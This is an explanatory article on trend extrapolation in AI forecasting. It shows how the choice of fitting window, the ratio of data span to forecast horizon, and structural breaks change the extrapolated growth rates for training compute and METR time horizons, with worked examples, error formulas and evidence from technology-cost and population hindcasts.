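# How the choice of fitting window changes growth rates extrapolated in AI forecasting

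## Growth rates, fitting windows and forecast horizons

Trend extrapolation means measuring how fast something grew in the past and projecting the same growth into the future. Forecasters apply it to artificial intelligence because some AI quantities have multiplied at a fairly steady pace for years and the method requires little more than a list of dates and values. Forecasters also have to choose how many past years to fit, which they can't determine from the list alone. Fitting the last three years often gives a different growth rate from fitting the last ten, and the gap between the two forecasts grows the further ahead they extend.

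Forecasters most often extrapolate two AI quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of AI models, puts it at 3 × 10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. The other quantity is the time horizon, a capability measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks lasting from one second to 30 hours, timed skilled people on most of them, and had models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its fitted success rate is one half. (It has nothing to do with the forecast horizon, which is a distance into the future.)

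### Log scales and units of growth

In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the time horizon rises from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for o3 (2025), a factor of 3,300. On a chart ten centimetres tall with a linear scale, GPT-2 would sit 0.03 millimetres above the axis, and the early part of the series would be invisible. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal factors, so the step from 2 to 4 seconds takes up as much room as the step from one hour to two. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year then forms a straight line, and the slope of the line gives the growth rate.

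Using a logarithmic scale affects the fit as well as the plot. A curve that minimises the error in the raw numbers depends mostly on the last two or three points, because only those are large.

A growth rate of 4x a year means that the quantity multiplies by four each year. If a line fitted to the base-10 logarithms of the quantity has a slope of *b* per year, the quantity multiplies by 10 to the power *b* each year, which is the same as growing by *b* orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year or doubling every 0.301/*b* years.

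| Growth rate | Orders of magnitude a year | Doublings a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 0.30 | 1.00 | 12 months |
| 3x a year | 0.48 | 1.58 | 7.6 months |
| 4x a year | 0.60 | 2.00 | 6.0 months |
| 5x a year | 0.70 | 2.32 | 5.2 months |
| 10x a year | 1.00 | 3.32 | 3.6 months |

Yearly growth factors and slopes are easier to combine than doubling times, because factors multiply and slopes add. Epoch AI splits the growth of training compute into faster hardware (1.41x a year), more hardware (1.69x) and longer training runs (1.53x), which multiply to about 3.6x. Doubling times can't be combined by simply adding or multiplying them. If one input doubles every 12 months and another every 6, their product doubles every 4, which is hard to see at a glance. A doubling time also approaches infinity as the slope nears zero, so it is unstable when growth is slow or the data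 are noisy.

Rounding a growth rate affects long forecasts more than it seems to. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives the growth of training compute since 2010 as 4.4x a year and also as a doubling roughly every six months. Growth of 4.4x a year is a doubling every 5.6 months, and a doubling every six months is growth of 4x a year. After eight years, extrapolations from the two rates differ by a factor of about two.

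A third AI measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), doesn't need the logarithm. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model. It set the scale arbitrarily, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful, not ratios. The best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year since September 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, which suggests that the ECI already behaves somewhat like a logarithm. Forecasters still have to choose which years to fit.

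### Two estimates of the rate

Suppose a quantity measured once a year for eight years has the invented values below. The third row gives the number of doublings from the first value to each value, which is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 256 | 2,048 |
| Doublings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

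The usual way to draw a line through such points is least squares: choose the line for which the vertical distances to the points, squared and added up, come out smallest. Writing *t* for the year and *y* for the logarithm, with bars for averages, the slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum (t-\bar t)(y-\bar y)}{\sum (t-\bar t)^2}$$

The fitting window is the span of past dates whose data go into the estimate. Eight yearly values span seven years from first to last, and the last four span three. For all eight values, the slope is 63/42, or 1.5 doublings a year. That is growth of 2.8x a year, or a doubling time of eight months. For the last four values, the slope is 10/5, or 2 doublings a year, which is growth of 4x a year.

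Kwa and colleagues get their doubling time this way, by regressing the logarithm of the time horizon on each model's release date. Economic statisticians do the same with trade and output. UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, notes in *Calculation methods* that the least-squares rate uses every observation in the period. The World Bank cautions that this rate is an average over the whole period and need not match the growth between any two dates in it. In the invented series, the yearly growth factors were 2, 4 and once 8, but never 2.8.

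Both agencies also report a simpler rate, calculated from only the first and last values. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used this method to forecast the costs of 53 technologies. They averaged the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost. The intermediate values cancel when these changes are added, so the average is the last logarithm minus the first, divided by the number of years. For the eight invented values, that is 11/7, or 1.57 doublings a year (3.0x). For the last four, it is 6/3, or 2 doublings a year, which happens to equal the least-squares answer.

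Whether to estimate growth from only the first and last points depends on whether the effects of a good or bad year last. Least squares, which uses every point, suits data that scatter independently around a fixed line. The average change, which uses only the endpoints, suits a random walk with drift, a model in which each period adds an average change plus a permanent shock. Under that model, the middle points hold no further information about the average change. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average for their technologies, especially at short horizons.

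The estimators also differ in how sensitive they are to an unusual last value. If the eighth value had been twice as large, the average change over the full window would rise by 0.14 doublings a year and the least-squares slope by 0.08. In the four-value window, they would rise by 0.33 and 0.30 respectively. Least squares therefore gives some protection against an unusual last value when the window is long, but hardly any when it is short.

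### Extending the line

The forecast horizon is how far beyond the last data point a forecast reaches. The horizon ratio is the length of the fitting window divided by the forecast horizon, so a ratio of 2 means two years of data for each year forecast. When METR uses six years of data to project about four years ahead, the ratio is about 1.5.

The central growth rate is the single rate that a forecaster extends. It gives the median forecast, which the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. (If the errors are symmetrical on the log scale, the mean of the raw quantity is higher than the median by an amount that depends on the size of the errors.) Forecasters usually put a range around the central rate, but the range may be calculated with the fitting window fixed. Kwa and colleagues give a doubling time of 207 days with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, which they obtained by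 resampling tasks and runs. Every resample covered the same years, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about which years to use.

With a rate in hand, a forecaster still needs a level to start from, the jump-off point. It can be the last observation or the end of the fitted line. Starting from the last observation, 2,048, the two windows give these forecasts for the invented series:

| Fitting window | Growth rate | Two years ahead | Horizon ratio | Eight years ahead | Horizon ratio |
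|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight values (7 years) | 2.8x a year | 16,384 | 3.5 | 8.4 million | 0.9 |
| Last four values (3 years) | 4x a year | 32,768 | 1.5 | 134 million | 0.4 |

The two growth rates differ by half a doubling per year, so the forecasts differ by a factor of 2 after two years and a factor of 16 after eight. The gap grows linearly on a log chart and exponentially in raw numbers. In Farmer and Lafond's error analysis, it corresponds to the term that multiplies the error in the rate by the horizon. The other term covers future random shocks.

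An error in level changes a forecast by the same factor at every horizon. The line through all eight values reaches only 861 by year 8, well under the observed 2,048, because growth sped up towards the end. With the same growth rate, a forecast that starts from the line is therefore lower than one that starts from the last observation by a factor of 2.4, both two years and eight years out. The four-value line ends at 1,448, which is low by a factor of 1.4. If both forecasters start from their own fitted lines, the choice of window affects the level as well as the rate, and the gap between their forecasts is 3.4x at two years and 27x at eight.

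Demographers have tested which starting point works better. In *Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data*, Stoeldraijer, van Duin and colleagues (2018) forecast life expectancy at age 65 in eight European countries from successive past dates and compared each forecast with what happened. Forecasts that started from the model's fitted values had an average error of 0.28 years one year ahead and 0.38 years five years ahead. Forecasts that started from the last observed values had average errors of 0.12 and 0.22 years. The difference was 0.16 years at both horizons, which is about what an error in level alone should produce. It was largest in countries such as the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where life expectancy had risen faster in the latest decade than in earlier ones, so the fitted line lagged behind the data, as it does in the invented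 series.

However, the last observation may be a fluke. Stoeldraijer and colleagues also tried starting from an average of recent years. Those forecasts were less accurate than ones starting from the last observation once the average covered several years, but they changed much less when another year of data was added.

The last observation in AI data is often a record-setting model, so it is likely to lie above the trend line. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) extends its fitted trend to forecast a one-month time horizon (167 working hours) in mid-2029. The model o3 lies above that trend. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, the target is 6.5 doublings away, which at 207 days each would take until the end of 2028. Changing the starting point therefore moves the forecast by perhaps half a year. Changing the growth rate can move it by several years, because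 the paper expresses fair confidence only in a range of one to four doublings a year, and across that range the same 6.5 doublings take between 1.6 and 6.5 years.

Training compute shows the same effect over a shorter period. Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 at 4x and 5x a year. By December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, these rates give 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, against an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ for Gemini Ultra. The test is weaker than it looks because the rates were estimated from data through May 2024, which included the models they were meant to predict. Three and a half years is also too short for the two projections to differ by more than about a factor of two, whereas over ten years they would differ by a factor of nine.

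METR uses the difference between level and rate to argue that its forecasts are robust to measurement error. If every time horizon were wrong by a factor of 10, the arrival dates would move by only around two years, because a factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. The shift is the same for near and distant targets.

But that holds only if the error is the same for early and late models, because an error that changes over time changes the slope of the fitted line. Kwa and colleagues may have found an example when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes for which annotators had estimated the human working time. The doubling time was around 70 days, about half the 143 days that their own tasks gave for 2024 models. They suspect that the annotators underestimated the times for the easiest fixes, which would make weaker,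 earlier models look worse than they were and so exaggerate the growth since.

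## The ratio of data span to forecast horizon

If the true growth rate never changes, different windows still give different rates because each contains its own run of good and bad years, but a forecaster can calculate the likely size of the resulting errors. Farmer and Lafond did so for the random walk with drift. Their formula implies that a short window makes a forecast less certain but not systematically too high or too low.

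### Two sources of error

Let *y* be the natural logarithm of the quantity. Each year *y* changes by a fixed amount μ, the true growth rate on the log scale, plus an independent random shock with mean zero and variance *K*². A forecaster with *m* years of data estimates μ by the average yearly change. This estimate equals μ plus the average of *m* past shocks, so its variance is *K*²/*m*.

The forecaster then starts from the last observation and extends the estimated rate, written with a hat, for *T* years. The forecast misses by

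$$T(\mu-\hat{\mu}) + (n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_T)$$

The first term is the mistake in the rate, repeated every year. The second is the sum of the shocks that arrive after the forecast. Multiplying a number by *T* multiplies its variance by *T*², so the first term has a variance of *K*²*T*²/*m*, while *T* independent shocks have a variance of *K*²*T*. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

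$$K^2\left(T+\frac{T^2}{m}\right) = K^2T\left(1+\frac{1}{R}\right)$$

Here *R* = *m*/*T* is the horizon ratio. The share of the expected squared error that comes from misestimating the rate is the first variance divided by the total, or 1/(1 + *R*).

| Horizon ratio | Share of squared error due to the rate | Typical error, compared with knowing the rate exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 2.24 times |
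| 0.5 | 67% | 1.73 times |
| 1 | 50% | 1.41 times |
| 2 | 33% | 1.22 times |
| 4 | 20% | 1.12 times |

Extra data reduce the typical forecast error (the standard deviation, or square root of the variance) with diminishing returns, and they cannot remove the part caused by future shocks. Raising the ratio of data span to forecast horizon from 1 to 2 reduces the typical error by 13%, and raising it from 2 to 4 reduces it by another 9%.

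The ratio determines what share of the error comes from each of the two sources, but the size of the error also depends on the horizon. A one-year forecast from two years of data and a ten-year forecast from twenty years of data both have a ratio of 2, but the ten-year forecast has a typical error 3.2 times as large.

The estimated rate depends only on the first and last values, so a hundred AI models released over three years would provide no more information about average growth than two models released three years apart. This assumes that the values follow a random walk and contain no measurement error.

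For a worked case, take *K* = 0.6. In a typical year, growth is then above or below its average by a factor of about 1.8, which is *e* to the power 0.6. The invented series of eight values has a *K* of 0.55. Among the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, transistor costs had a *K* of 0.24 and DNA sequencing 0.83, and faster-improving technologies generally had larger values. A forecaster looks five years ahead, with either 5 or 15 years of data:

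| | 5 years of data | 15 years of data | Rate known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon ratio | 1 | 3 | – |
| *T* + *T*²/*m* | 10 | 6.67 | 5 |
| Error variance | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Typical error on the log scale | 1.90 | 1.55 | 1.34 |
| The same as a factor | 6.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

Tripling the data reduces the typical forecast error from a factor of 6.7 to a factor of 4.7. Most of the remaining error would persist even if the forecaster knew the growth rate exactly.

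In practice the forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same few yearly changes. If the estimate is too low by chance, the outcome looks further from the forecast than it should. Farmer and Lafond showed that the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance, is larger than *T* + *T*²/*m* by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). That factor is 2 with 5 years of data and 1.17 with 15, and it has no finite value with 3 or fewer.

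This doesn't make the central forecast worse, but the interval should be wider, based on Student's *t* distribution rather than the normal one. If the estimated *K* is 0.6, the 95% interval extends a factor of about 190 either side of the median with 5 years of data and about 28 with 15. A normal distribution would give 41 and 21. Monthly or quarterly data would help because they give more changes from which to estimate *K*, though they don't improve the estimate of the rate.

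Sampson had already derived the formula in 1991, as Farmer and Lafond acknowledge, but without the small-sample factor, because he used the true variance. He also showed that the *T*² term remains when the forecaster fits a regression line instead of averaging the yearly changes, and when the random shocks take more general forms.

### Errors around a fixed line

The value of extra data is quite different if the points scatter independently around a fixed line. The standard error of a least-squares slope is the typical scatter, σ, divided by the square root of the sum of squared distances from the middle of the window. For yearly data covering *m* years, it works out as

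$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m(m+1)(m+2)/12}} \approx \frac{3.5\,\sigma}{m^{1.5}}$$

A longer window adds points and puts the outer ones further from the middle, where they have more leverage on the slope. Lengthening the window from 5 to 15 years therefore cuts the standard error of the slope by a factor of 4.4. If the data follow a random walk, the factor is only 1.7, the square root of three.

Standard regression software uses the fixed-line formula whether or not it fits the data, and this can greatly understate the slope's uncertainty when shocks accumulate. With *K* = 0.6 and 15 years of yearly data, the software would typically report a standard error of about 0.036 for the slope, while the true standard error would be 0.165, more than four times as large. Fitting a line adds little to the true error, since averaging the yearly changes instead would only reduce it to 0.155. The reported error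 is too small partly because a random walk wanders away from its trend and stays away for years, so neighbouring residuals are similar, and 16 of them contain much less information than 16 independent errors would. The line also tilts to follow the wandering, which makes the residuals smaller.

The interval around the forecast also leaves out the shocks that will accumulate later. For the same 15 years of data, the textbook formula gives a typical error of 0.81 five years ahead, a factor of 2.2. The actual typical error of a forecast read off the fitted line would be 1.82, a factor of 6.2. Farmer and Lafond mention several earlier studies that found that intervals calculated from residuals tend to be too narrow in practice.

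Adding data can make the overconfidence worse. With 5 years of data, the true standard error of the slope is 2.6 times the reported one, and with 15 years it is 4.6 times. The reported error would fall roughly as *m* to the power 1.5 if the scatter stayed the same size. The scatter doesn't stay the same size for a random walk, but the reported error still falls faster than the true error. A very tight regression interval from a long series therefore doesn't prove that the growth rate is well measured.

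### The median rate and the mean forecast

The derivation gives no reason to lower the central growth rate when the window is short. If shocks are symmetrical, the average of *m* past shocks is as likely to be positive as negative, whether *m* is 3 or 30. A forecaster with three years of data should therefore extrapolate the growth rate from those years and put a wide range around it. If the underlying growth rate is constant, lowering the median forecast as a precaution makes it too low on average. Lowering the central rate requires a reason other than the ratio, such as evidence that growth tends to slow.

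On the same assumption, a forecaster who has both a short and a long window should use the long one, but shouldn't be surprised that they disagree. The difference between the rate from the last *k* years and the rate from all *m* years has a variance of *K*²(1/*k* − 1/*m*). With *K* = 0.6, *k* = 5 and *m* = 15, the typical difference is a factor of 1.24 a year. If the long window gives 4x a year, the last five years could easily give 3.2x or 5x by chance, and the forecasts would differ by a factor of three after five years of extrapolation.

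In the invented series, the average change over the last three years exceeds the full-window average by only about 1.25 times the typical difference, even though the series appears to be accelerating. With so few points, it is hard to tell a change in the growth rate from chance variation.

Uncertainty about the growth rate raises the mean forecast even when it doesn't change the median. If a forecaster thinks growth of 2x and 8x a year equally likely, the middle rate on a log scale is 4x, which gives growth of 1,024x in five years. The two rates give 32x and 32,768x, which average 16,400x because the high rate raises the average far more than the low rate lowers it.

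If the error on the log scale is normal, the mean exceeds the median by a factor of *e* to the power of half the error variance. In the worked case this factor is 6.0 with 5 years of data, 3.3 with 15, and 2.5 with a known rate. A shorter window therefore raises the mean forecast but doesn't change the expected log forecast. The effect grows with the square of the horizon. Farmer and Lafond point out that even the expected cost of an improving technology eventually goes to infinity, because there is a small chance that its true trend is upward. They forecast the median for this reason, and because it doesn't require estimating the variance.

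### When the average itself may wander

Economists face similar ratios when they forecast growth or inflation decades ahead. In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, Müller and Watson (2016) studied forecasts whose horizon is a sizeable fraction of the sample length. They define *r* as the horizon divided by the length of the data, which is the inverse of the horizon ratio *R*. Most of their tests use *r* = 0.5, or *R* = 2.

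They start with a series that has a constant average, for which the width of the interval for the average over the forecast period is proportional to the square root of (1 + 1/*r*)/*m*. Multiplying by the horizon converts average growth into total growth and gives the formula above, the square root of *T* + *T*²/*m*. The interval for the level keeps widening as the horizon lengthens, but the interval for the average growth rate narrows, because good and bad years cancel out, until only the error in the estimated rate is left.

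Müller and Watson then drop the assumption of a constant average and allow growth to be persistent, meaning that spells of fast or slow growth can last a long time. Persistence widens the interval and moves its centre towards recent growth rates. US output per person grew slowly at the end of their data, which run from 1947 to 2014, so a persistent model gives a lower central forecast for the next 25 years than a constant-average model, which stays centred on the full-sample average.

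It is hard to estimate from the data how persistent a series is. With 60 years of data and a 30-year forecast, the uncertainty depends on swings that last longer than about ten years, and 60 years contain few of those. Müller and Watson therefore built intervals that remain valid across a range of persistence. For average US inflation from 2014 to 2039, their 90% interval is −2.6% to 6.8% a year, while the constant-average model gives 1.4% to 5.7%. For growth in output per person, both methods give an upper limit of 3.0%, but the lower limit is 0.9% under the constant-average model and −0.3% under theirs.

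One test of the intervals used daily financial data, which supply many separate periods. Each forecast used 260 days to predict the average over the next 130, so the ratio was always 2. For stock returns, whose average is fairly stable, the 90% interval from the constant-average model contained the outcome 88% of the time. For the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, which drifts for long periods, it contained the outcome only 24% of the time. The more cautious intervals contained the outcome 93% and 85% of the time, respectively.

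The ratio and the formula were the same in both cases, but the interval failed for interest rates because their average wasn't constant. For growth rates that drift in this way, *T* + *T*²/*m* gives a minimum for the uncertainty, and the choice of window also affects the centre of the forecast.

These results don't count against the random walk as a model of levels. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* compares six models on ten economic variables from many countries, and finds that a random walk is reasonably well calibrated for variables that plausibly have no fixed average, such as the Treasury bill rate. For AI trends, the open question is whether the yearly growth rate scatters around a stable average, as stock returns do, or behaves like an interest rate.

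### Hindcasts of technology costs

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by hindcasting. For each technology and each past year, they estimated the rate from the latest few changes, forecast every later year for which they had data, and compared the forecasts with what happened. They used a standard window of only five years so that short series could supply many forecasts. This produced 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years, so the ratio of data span to horizon was as low as 0.25.

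The errors grew with the horizon in roughly the proportion the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to positive autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Over many years, such shocks add up to larger errors than independent shocks of the same size would.

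They used a model in which each year's change includes 0.63 times the previous year's shock. For a given yearly variance, this multiplies the long-run squared error by 1.9, which accounts for the gap. In the worked case, the typical error of a five-year forecast rises from a factor of 6.7 to about 11 with 5 years of data, and from a factor of 4.7 to 7.6 with 15 years.

The value 0.63 is less certain than the shape of the error curve. Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the hindcast errors, so the agreement in overall size isn't an independent test. Direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, but estimates from such short series are poor, and a value of 0.25 failed the statistical tests. Farmer and Lafond still accept that using a single value for every technology is probably wrong.

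Correcting for autocorrelation in the yearly shocks can matter a good deal for a long forecast. "How predictable is technological progress?" uses 33 yearly changes in the price of solar panels to forecast from 2013 to 2030, a ratio of about 1.9. Its central forecast is that the price keeps falling by roughly 10% a year, and it gives a probability of about 5% that the 2030 price will be above the 2013 price. If the shocks are treated as independent, the same calculation gives only a little over 1%.

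Farmer and Lafond compared fitting windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 years and found that forecast errors fell with each increase in length, roughly as expected if growth rates were constant. They also tried windows of up to 35 years, with similar results, though only five technologies had enough data for a 35-year window.

Part of that improvement comes from dividing each forecast error by the *K* estimated from the same window, and a four-year window often gives a *K* that is much too small. For a 20-year forecast with independent shocks, the formula predicts that the normalised squared error should fall by a factor of about 7 as the window grows from 4 to 16 years. More accurate forecasts account for a factor of 2.7. The rest comes from better estimates of *K*, which improve the interval but not the central forecast.

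Their sample also favours steady trends. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the middle of the record couldn't have known which technologies to drop. Some of the remaining technologies did clearly change trend, and the test includes the resulting errors, but a long window is likely to look good on series selected for long-run improvement.

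Progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons. For horizons of up to 11 years, the difference could easily have been due to chance. Beyond that, there was some evidence of a real bias, but it was based on fewer technologies. A random walk with constant drift predicts no such bias, so this is weak evidence for lowering the central rate in very long forecasts. It comes from how past forecasts turned out, not from the ratio of data span to forecast horizon.

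An earlier study of a similar database, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), used regression lines to hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, fitting each line to all the data available before the forecast date. The error was large at the shortest horizons and then grew steadily, with the square root of the log error rising by about 0.025 for each additional year. A large initial error is expected when forecasts start from a fitted line instead of the last observation. Nagy and colleagues considered starting from the last observation but preferred the line, partly because its errors were more stable.

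Nagy and colleagues used data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of solar electricity. They predicted 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five. The ratio of data span to forecast horizon falls from 2.9 to 1.5 between the two dates. Their results confirm that errors grow with the horizon but don't compare short and long windows, because they always used every earlier year of data.

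### Looking back as far as one looks forward

Demographers have a rule of thumb that the data used to fit a trend should cover about as many years as the forecast. Rayer (2004), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Trend Extrapolation Methods for Population Projections*, calls this a general recommendation and credits it to Alho and Spencer (1997). Rayer (2008), in *Population Forecast Errors*, also cites Murdock and colleagues (1991). He says the data span should correspond to the horizon, which is a ratio of 1. Forecasters who require only that the data cover at least as many years as the forecast are using a looser version of the rule.

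The formula gives some support to the rule that the data should cover a period at least as long as the forecast horizon, because below a ratio of 1 the misestimated growth rate causes most of the squared error. But the typical error falls smoothly as the ratio rises, so a forecaster with a ratio of 0.9 is only slightly worse off than one with 1.1. If growth is constant, more data are always better, so there is no reason to stop at 1.

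The most direct tests come from population forecasts. Smith and Sincich (1990) varied the base period, the demographers' term for the fitting window, in forecasts for US states 10 to 30 years ahead. Rayer reports that accuracy improved as they lengthened the base period to ten years and hardly changed after that. The exception was rapidly growing states at horizons of 20 to 30 years, where a 20-year base period gave considerably smaller errors than a 10-year one for two of the methods, including exponential extrapolation. It also reduced the tendency to forecast too much growth.

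Ten years of data were enough for 30-year forecasts for the average state, although under the rule they should have been clearly too few for most forecasts of that length.

Rayer extended the test to 2,482 US counties over the whole twentieth century, with base periods and horizons of 10 to 50 years. The length of the base period again made little difference for most methods, although 20 years was often somewhat better than 10. For exponential extrapolation, the method closest to extending a growth rate, 10-year base periods always gave the largest median error, and longer ones had about equal errors.

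The median doesn't reflect a few extremely large errors. When Rayer extrapolated 10 years of growth exponentially for 50 years, a few fast-growing counties pushed the mean error into the millions of per cent. The mean error fell below 10,000% with a 20-year base period and to 612% with a 40-year one. The rule is most useful in cases like these, where rapid growth is compounded over a horizon several times as long as the data.

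Rayer's 2008 comparison is fairer because it used the same five target years for every combination of 10-, 20- and 30-year base periods and horizons. Twenty years was usually the best base period whatever the horizon, whereas under the matching rule the best period should have lengthened with the horizon. The differences between base periods were again small, and in most cases averaging the forecasts from all three was better still.

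The constant-growth formula doesn't describe these results any better. It predicts that using 30 years of data instead of 10 reduces the typical error of a 30-year forecast by 29%. Counties don't grow at constant rates, so older data add information but also reflect outdated growth rates, and the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out.

The population studies also supply only a handful of independent tests, because the thousands of counties they cover shared the same few decades. Rayer found that the year in which a forecast began affected its bias much more than the length of the data span or the forecast horizon. All the ten-year forecasts made from 1980 were too high on average, and all those made from 1970 and 1990 were too low, because national growth changed in the meantime.

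A longer window can make forecasts less accurate. *The accuracy of general practitioner workforce projections* reports errors for five-year-ahead forecasts of the number of family doctors, made from each year between 1993 and 2006. The mean absolute error was 1.9% with 5 years of data, 3.0% with 10 and 4.2% with 15. This is consistent with matching the window to the horizon, and it contradicts any version of the rule in which more data are always safer. The same pattern would also appear if recent years were more relevant than old ones. The 14 forecasts overlap, so a single change in workforce growth could have produced the whole pattern.

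Together, the tests support avoiding very short windows, especially when growth is fast and the horizon is long, but they give little support for treating a ratio of 1 as a target or a threshold. Farmer and Lafond made 20-year forecasts from five years of changes, a ratio far below the one the rule requires, and after correcting for autocorrelation, the errors were about as large as their model predicted. The short window made the forecasts less precise, but they were still usable as long as the stated range was wide enough to reflect the lost precision.

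## When the growth rate changes inside the window

A longer window improves a forecast if the growth rate stayed constant throughout it. If the rate changed partway through, the early data reflect a rate that no longer applies, and including more of them moves the estimate further from the current rate. Statisticians call such a change a structural break. The term also covers a one-off change in the level of a series, which distorts a fitted growth rate differently.

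### What a fitted line reports after a break

The average yearly change weights every year's growth equally, but least squares gives the middle years more weight. In the invented series of eight values, the seven yearly changes were 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3 doublings. The least-squares slope is a weighted average of these changes, with weights of 7, 12, 15, 16, 15, 12 and 7 out of 84, which gives the 1.5 doublings a year calculated earlier. The last year's 3 doublings have a weight of one seventh in the average change but only one twelfth in the slope.

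With many evenly spaced points, the weights follow a simple curve. Let *s* be the fraction of the window that has passed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A little extra growth at *s* raises every later point by the same amount, and its effect on the slope is

$$12\int_s^1 \left(u-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)du = 6s(1-s)$$

Extra growth at the very start of the window raises nearly all the points equally, so the fitted line moves up but barely tilts, and extra growth at the very end raises too few points to tilt it much. If the growth rate changes at fraction *b* of the window, the new rate's total weight in the fitted slope is the sum of the weights from *b* to 1, which is 1 − 3*b*² + 2*b*³.

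The table shows what the two methods report when growth of 2x a year becomes 8x a year.

| Share of window after the break | Weight of the new rate in the slope | Least squares | Average yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 2.1x a year | 2.3x a year |
| 25% | 16% | 2.5x a year | 2.8x a year |
| 50% | 50% | 4.0x a year | 4.0x a year |
| 75% | 84% | 6.4x a year | 5.7x a year |

If a quantity grows 2x a year for nine years and then 8x a year for three, a least-squares fit to all twelve years gives about 2.5x a year, a rate at which the quantity never grew. The fitted line ends a factor of ten below the last observation. If 8x growth continues for another three years, a forecast that applies the fitted rate from the last observation will be too low by a factor of 33. A forecast that extends the fitted line will be too low by a factor of about 350.

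If a forecaster keeps adding new data without dropping the old, the fitted slope takes a long time to approach the new growth rate. The new rate gets half the weight only once it has lasted as long as the old one, which takes nine years in this example. But a few old years at the start of a mostly new window have little effect. If they make up 10% of the window, the old rate gets only 3% of the weight.

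Developers have released far more AI models in recent years, so the data points are not evenly spaced in time. The fitted slope gives the most weight to the growth rate at the average date of the points. So if the growth rate changed inside the window, two databases that cover the same years can give different slopes just because one includes more models from recent years.

### A jump in level

Sometimes a series jumps once and then continues to grow at its old rate. This might happen when a database starts to count a new kind of model, or when one developer spends ten times as much as anyone had before. A jump is a burst of growth at a single moment, so the same weights apply. A jump of log size *J* at fraction *b* of a window *L* years long adds 6*b*(1 − *b*)*J*/*L* to the least-squares slope. The same jump adds *J*/*L* to the average yearly change, wherever in the window it falls.

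Suppose a quantity grows at 4x a year for six years, apart from a single tenfold jump. A least-squares fit gives 7.1x a year if the jump comes in the middle and 4.9x if it comes nine tenths of the way through. The average change is 5.9x a year in both cases. Extending any of these rates assumes that similar jumps will keep happening.

Fitting two parallel lines with a gap between them recovers the 4x. The years before a jump still help estimate growth, but the years before a change in the growth rate may not. In a short, noisy series, it can be hard to tell a jump from a change in the growth rate.

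### How many earlier years to keep

A forecaster who knew when the growth rate changed could discard all the earlier data. That would remove the bias from the old growth rate but might leave too few years to measure the new one. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks*, showed that keeping some of the earlier data can reduce the expected squared error.

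The trade-off is easy to derive for the average yearly change of a random walk. Let *d* be the difference between the new and old growth rates in natural logarithms, *n* the number of years since the break, and *v* the number of earlier years that the forecaster keeps. Old years make up *v*/(*n* + *v*) of the window, so on average the estimate misses the new rate by that share of *d*. The variance of the estimate is *K*²/(*n* + *v*), where *K*² is the variance of the yearly shocks, as before. The expected squared error in the rate is the squared bias plus the variance:

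$$d^2\left(\frac{v}{n+v}\right)^2+\frac{K^2}{n+v}$$

Adding earlier years raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero shows that old years should make up a share *K*²/(2*d*²*n*) of the window, and so

$$v=\frac{K^2 n}{2d^2 n-K^2}$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, or the formula gives more years than the data cover, each extra year reduces the error and the forecaster should keep them all. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) gives an equivalent formula in terms of *d*/*K*, the size of the break relative to the noise.

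With *K* = 0.6, the best number of earlier years is:

| Change in growth rate | 2 years after the break | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x to 5x a year | all | all | 13 | 5.7 |
| 3x to 4x a year | all | 7.9 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 2x to 4x a year | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When the growth rate changes from 2x to 4x, only about five months of the old data are worth keeping. A change from 4x to 5x is small enough that the forecaster should use all the old data for the first three years after it.

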